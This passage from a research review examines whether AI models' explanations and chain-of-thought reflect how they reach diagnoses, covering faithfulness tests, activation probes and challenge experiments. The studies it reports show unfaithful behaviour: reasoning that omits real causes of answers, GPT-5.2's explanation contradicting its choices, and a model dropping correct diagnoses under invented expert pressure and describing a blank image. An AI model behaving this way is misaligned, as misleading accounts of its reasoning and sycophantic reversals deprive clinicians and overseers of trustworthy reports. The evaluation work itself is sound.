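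Other evidence on models' self-knowledge is mixed. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo cite research in which models often mispredicted how a change to a prompt would affect their answers. But *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that when researchers trained models to explain themselves, the explanations kept up with changes in the models' behaviour even though the training examples stayed the same.

The outside models had the whole case, unlike the observers in the job applicant experiment, so the comparison tests a model's information about itself. It provides little evidence of whether the model's explanation draws on the particular patient. To detect a prior-driven explanation, an evaluator would need a third writer who gets only the type of case and the answer. If that writer's explanation helped the predictor as much as the model's own, the details in the model's explanation would not be improving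 the predictions. The same design would work for software failures, where one writer could get the error logs and the other only the fact that a website failed after an update.

Good average results can also hide very misleading explanations. Depending on the model, 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, although the explanation implied that it would let the car continue straight again.

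Some of the failures occur because models answer inconsistently, which no explanation could fix. Mayne and colleagues estimated how much this inconsistency limits prediction for two models by running the cases repeatedly. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78%, compared with 36% for the real predictors. Most of the shortfall must therefore have another cause, such as incomplete explanations or predictors that misread them.

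### How GPT-5 explained its mistakes

Chen and colleagues examined GPT-5's written reasoning on the MedEinst trap cases it failed, and sorted the errors into three groups by how the reasoning treated the new finding. In about 35% of the errors, which they call "blindness", the reasoning never mentioned the finding. In 43% ("underthinking"), it mentioned the finding but did not weigh it properly. In 22% ("overthinking"), it explained the finding away, keeping the old diagnosis.

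The 43% and 22% are probably shares of all GPT-5's errors, although the paper's text describes them as shares of the cases in which GPT-5 acknowledged the deciding finding. The three figures add up to exactly 100%, and the paper's wording would leave 35% of the acknowledged cases without a category. If so, GPT-5 mentioned the deciding finding in about two-thirds of its wrong answers, and a grader who gave credit for mentioning it would have passed most of these explanations.

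Chen and colleagues suggest that strong priors filter out unexpected symptoms before the model starts to reason about them. The written text can't establish this, because a model can process a finding without writing about it. OpenAI also doesn't show users GPT-5's full reasoning, so a finding missing from the visible text may have appeared in the hidden part.

A GPT-5 model did the sorting, and human experts checked a subset with good agreement (above 0.8, where 1 is perfect). The analysis covered only errors. If GPT-5 also left out the deciding finding in a third of its correct answers, the omission could not explain why it failed. Reviews of doctors' known mistakes have the same problem. The third category also depends on the answer key. For the young man with chest pain, an argument that his smoking and family history outweigh his past thrombosis would look like explaining away the finding,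 but some doctors might agree with it.

### How much a citation is worth

A citation in a model's explanation is evidence about how the model reached its answer, and an evaluator can measure the strength of that evidence with a likelihood ratio. Suppose a swap test on 100 patients shows that the NS1 result changed the model's diagnosis in 40 cases. The model's explanations cited the result in 30 of those 40 cases (75%) and in 40 of the other 60 (67%). The likelihood ratio is 75 ÷ 67, or about 1.1, so a citation of the NS1 result would raise the probability that the result had changed the diagnosis from 40% to only 43%.

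If the model had cited the result in 6 of the 60 cases where it made no difference, the ratio would be 7.5 and the probability would rise to 83%. Citations can therefore be informative, but only a behavioural test can show whether they are. The ratio for one model or disease may not hold for another.

### Whether written reasoning reflects the process

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) helped raise doubts about whether models' reasoning is faithful. They added hints pointing to a particular answer, then checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned them. If a hint changes the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. In the dengue clinic, the hint could be a note that the referring doctor suspects influenza.

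Mayne and colleagues object that newer models follow such hints less often, so the test has fewer and fewer cases to detect. When a model ignores the hint, the evaluator can't tell whether it would have admitted using it. They quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which acknowledged that the company had no viable dedicated evaluation of whether reasoning was faithful.

Other tests alter the reasoning itself. An evaluator can cut it short, insert a mistake, replace it with meaningless symbols or paraphrase its first part, then see whether the answer changes. The evaluator can instead make the model unlearn the knowledge behind one reasoning step and check whether the answer changes.

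Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, asked whether these tests measure the same property. If they do, training a model to score better on one test should also raise its scores on the others. Their method, FaithMATE, checks this by training a model on one test and then scoring it on the rest. They used three small open models (Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B) and two sets of multiple-choice questions about science and logic.

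Among the four tests that alter the reasoning, training for one improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. If the tests had nothing in common and scores were equally likely to rise or fall, about 36 of each 72 would have improved. Training for the unlearning test improved scores on the other tests more often, in 47 of 55 comparisons. The tests are therefore related but not interchangeable, so a model that looks faithful on one may look unfaithful on another.

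Some of the disagreement may be built into the tests. A faithful reasoner should change its answer when someone inserts a mistake into its reasoning, but not when someone only rewords it. Training that makes a model more sensitive to every change in the text would therefore raise its score on the first test but lower it on the second. Flip rates measured without a paraphrase control have the same weakness, because they can also rise when a model simply becomes more sensitive to wording.

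These tests alter the model's written reasoning to see whether its answer depends on that reasoning, so even perfect scores would not show that a diagnosis rests on the patient's findings. Suppose an evaluator deletes the sentence about the positive NS1 test from the reasoning, and the model still answers "dengue". The model may have used the test result directly from the notes. The answer could also depend completely on the written reasoning when the only reason given there is that dengue is common in the city. To find out whether the evidence affects the diagnosis, an evaluator has to alter the case.

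### Firmness under challenge

A doctor who doubts a model's diagnosis can also challenge it and see whether the model changes its answer. *Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model gives up its answer more easily when it had little evidence. It used the 60 image questions from the Italian medical exam that the same team had used in its earlier study of blank images. A leading commercial model, which the paper does not name, answered each question with the real image or a blank one. The researchers then challenged its answer ten times in a row.

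They challenged the model in two ways. In the milder challenge, they only asked whether it was sure and told it to reconsider. In the stronger one, they claimed that three independent specialists had reviewed the case and agreed on a specific different answer. The table shows how often the model changed its answer after the first challenge, for questions it had answered in both conditions.

| Challenge | Real image | Blank image |
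|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" (56 questions) | 62.5% | 51.8% |
| Three invented specialists (54 questions) | 94.4% | 98.1% |

When challenged, the model changed its diagnoses about as often with real images as with blank ones. Under the milder challenge, it changed them, if anything, more often with the real image. A second commercial model, tested with the invented specialists on 38 questions, changed 34.2% of its answers with the image and 36.8% without it.

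The stronger challenge was not a sensitive test because the first model gave up almost every answer even with the real image, which left little room for it to give up more with a blank one. With so few questions, the results also can't rule out a modest difference. The model's answers were somewhat unstable even before any challenge. When the researchers repeated the run, its first answers changed on 3 of the 60 questions with real images and 5 with blank ones.

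A bigger problem is that a model may not use an image it is given. In the earlier study, the first model had answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly every time, with or without the image. It may have relied on the written case history in both conditions, in which case the image would not have made its answers firmer. Felizzi and colleagues included the other 22 questions partly for this reason, but there were only four that the model answered correctly with the image and not without it. It abandoned all four correct answers at the first challenge, even with the image available.

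In one of those four cases, the model read a heart tracing correctly, diagnosed a heart attack affecting the front wall and explicitly ruled out one at the back. After hearing about the three specialists, it changed its answer and redescribed the same tracing to fit their diagnosis.

The model usually answered even when it had noted that evidence was missing. It pointed out the blank image on 35 of the 60 questions but still answered 29 of those. In another run with a blank image, it first wrote that no heart tracing was visible, then described an irregular rhythm when asked whether it was sure. After two more challenges, it wrote that the image appeared empty and then gave another answer.

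The challenges in this experiment also differ from clinical evidence. "Are you sure?" has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it should not change the answer, while agreement among three specialists would be a good reason to reconsider if it were real. Felizzi and colleagues propose a better test for future work, in which the challenger makes a false claim about something visible in the image. A model that uses the image should reject the claim, but it would have no basis for doing so if the image were blank.

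### Probes that read a model's activations

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text and images. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something about the model's behaviour from these numbers. *Mirage Probes* describes probes that predict when a model answers a question about an image without relying on the image. The main results cover two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct.

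Nobody can directly observe whether a model relied on an image, so the researchers inferred it by comparing the model's responses to each question with and without the image. If both responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the response with the image "mirage-like". If the model said it could not answer when the image was withheld, they labelled the response with the image "non-mirage-like". They excluded cases in which the model answered confidently both times but changed its answer or description, because those cases could fit either label.

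The probe's labels therefore come from a removal test and share its weaknesses. A model that reads a scan carefully will still get the mirage label if the patient's history would have led it to the same answer in similar words. A probe trained on these labels learns to repeat the mistake.

To stop the probes from just recognising topics, the researchers had another model reword each question. They then kept pairs in which one wording produced a mirage-like response and the other, with the same image, did not. On radiology questions, the best simple probe of the main signal passing between Qwen's layers was right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that saw only the words of the response was right 59% of the time. On general college-level questions, the figures were 58% and 55%. The activations seem to contain some information about image use that the wording doesn't,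 at least in radiology, but far too little to settle whether one patient's diagnosis relied on the scan.

Another probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and reached 96% accuracy on the same radiology questions. But the labels also depend on what the model wrote without the image, so part of this accuracy may result from how the labels were defined. The probe requires a second run without the image, and an evaluator who has done that can compare the two answers directly.

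*Mirage Probes* suggests that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model forms something like a false image internally, and in the other it answers from the text alone. The paper presents this as a hypothesis based on correlational evidence. A probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. To show that a signal matters, researchers would have to change it inside the model and see whether the model's use of the image also changes.

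### Components that favour memory or the supplied text

Another approach is to examine attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. In tests where the supplied text contradicts what a model learned in training, some heads seem to promote the learned answer and others the answer in the text. If these roles were stable, a developer could weaken the heads that promote learned answers whenever a model needed to follow a patient's notes.

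But the heads' roles can switch when the conflict changes slightly. *Memory vs. Context* cites a 2025 analysis by Li and colleagues for this. In that analysis, altering a single head also did not reliably push a model towards either source, and the effect of altering several heads together did not always equal the sum of their individual effects.

The behaviour researchers use to label the heads is also unstable. *Memory vs. Context* gave 31 open models a false statement about a country's capital, then asked for the capital. Rewording the question alone changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the remembered answer by up to 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8B, a small older model, inserting a paragraph about plant cells before the question raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93%. The same kind of insertion lowered that share in several newer models. A head labelled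 using one form of the question may therefore behave differently with another.

Like the memorisation ratio, such labels mean little if the model never knew the fact. *Memory vs. Context* found that the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models could not name who wrote any of the books in its set, even without a conflicting statement.

The same study used the logit lens, which converts the signal after each layer of the model into word probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. The remembered and supplied answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. The logit lens shows where a preference becomes readable, but a preference for "influenza" in a late layer could come from the prior, the notes or both.

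All these methods need a model's activations, and many also need its weights, the numbers fixed by training. Outside evaluators can get these for open models but usually not for commercial ones, so they depend on the developers to run the tests or grant access. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) explores whether a model can learn to describe its internal workings, and whether it does so better than explanation methods built from other models. Such descriptions would make the results easier to read, but researchers would still need access to the internals to check them.

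For diagnosis, an evaluator with access to the model's internals could get better labels from a swap test, by recording whether the model changes "influenza" to "dengue" when the NS1 result changes. A probe trained on these labels might flag doubtful diagnoses without a second version of every case. It would need testing on diseases outside its training set, because it could score well on the original ones by learning which diagnoses the model tends to keep when the evidence changes.
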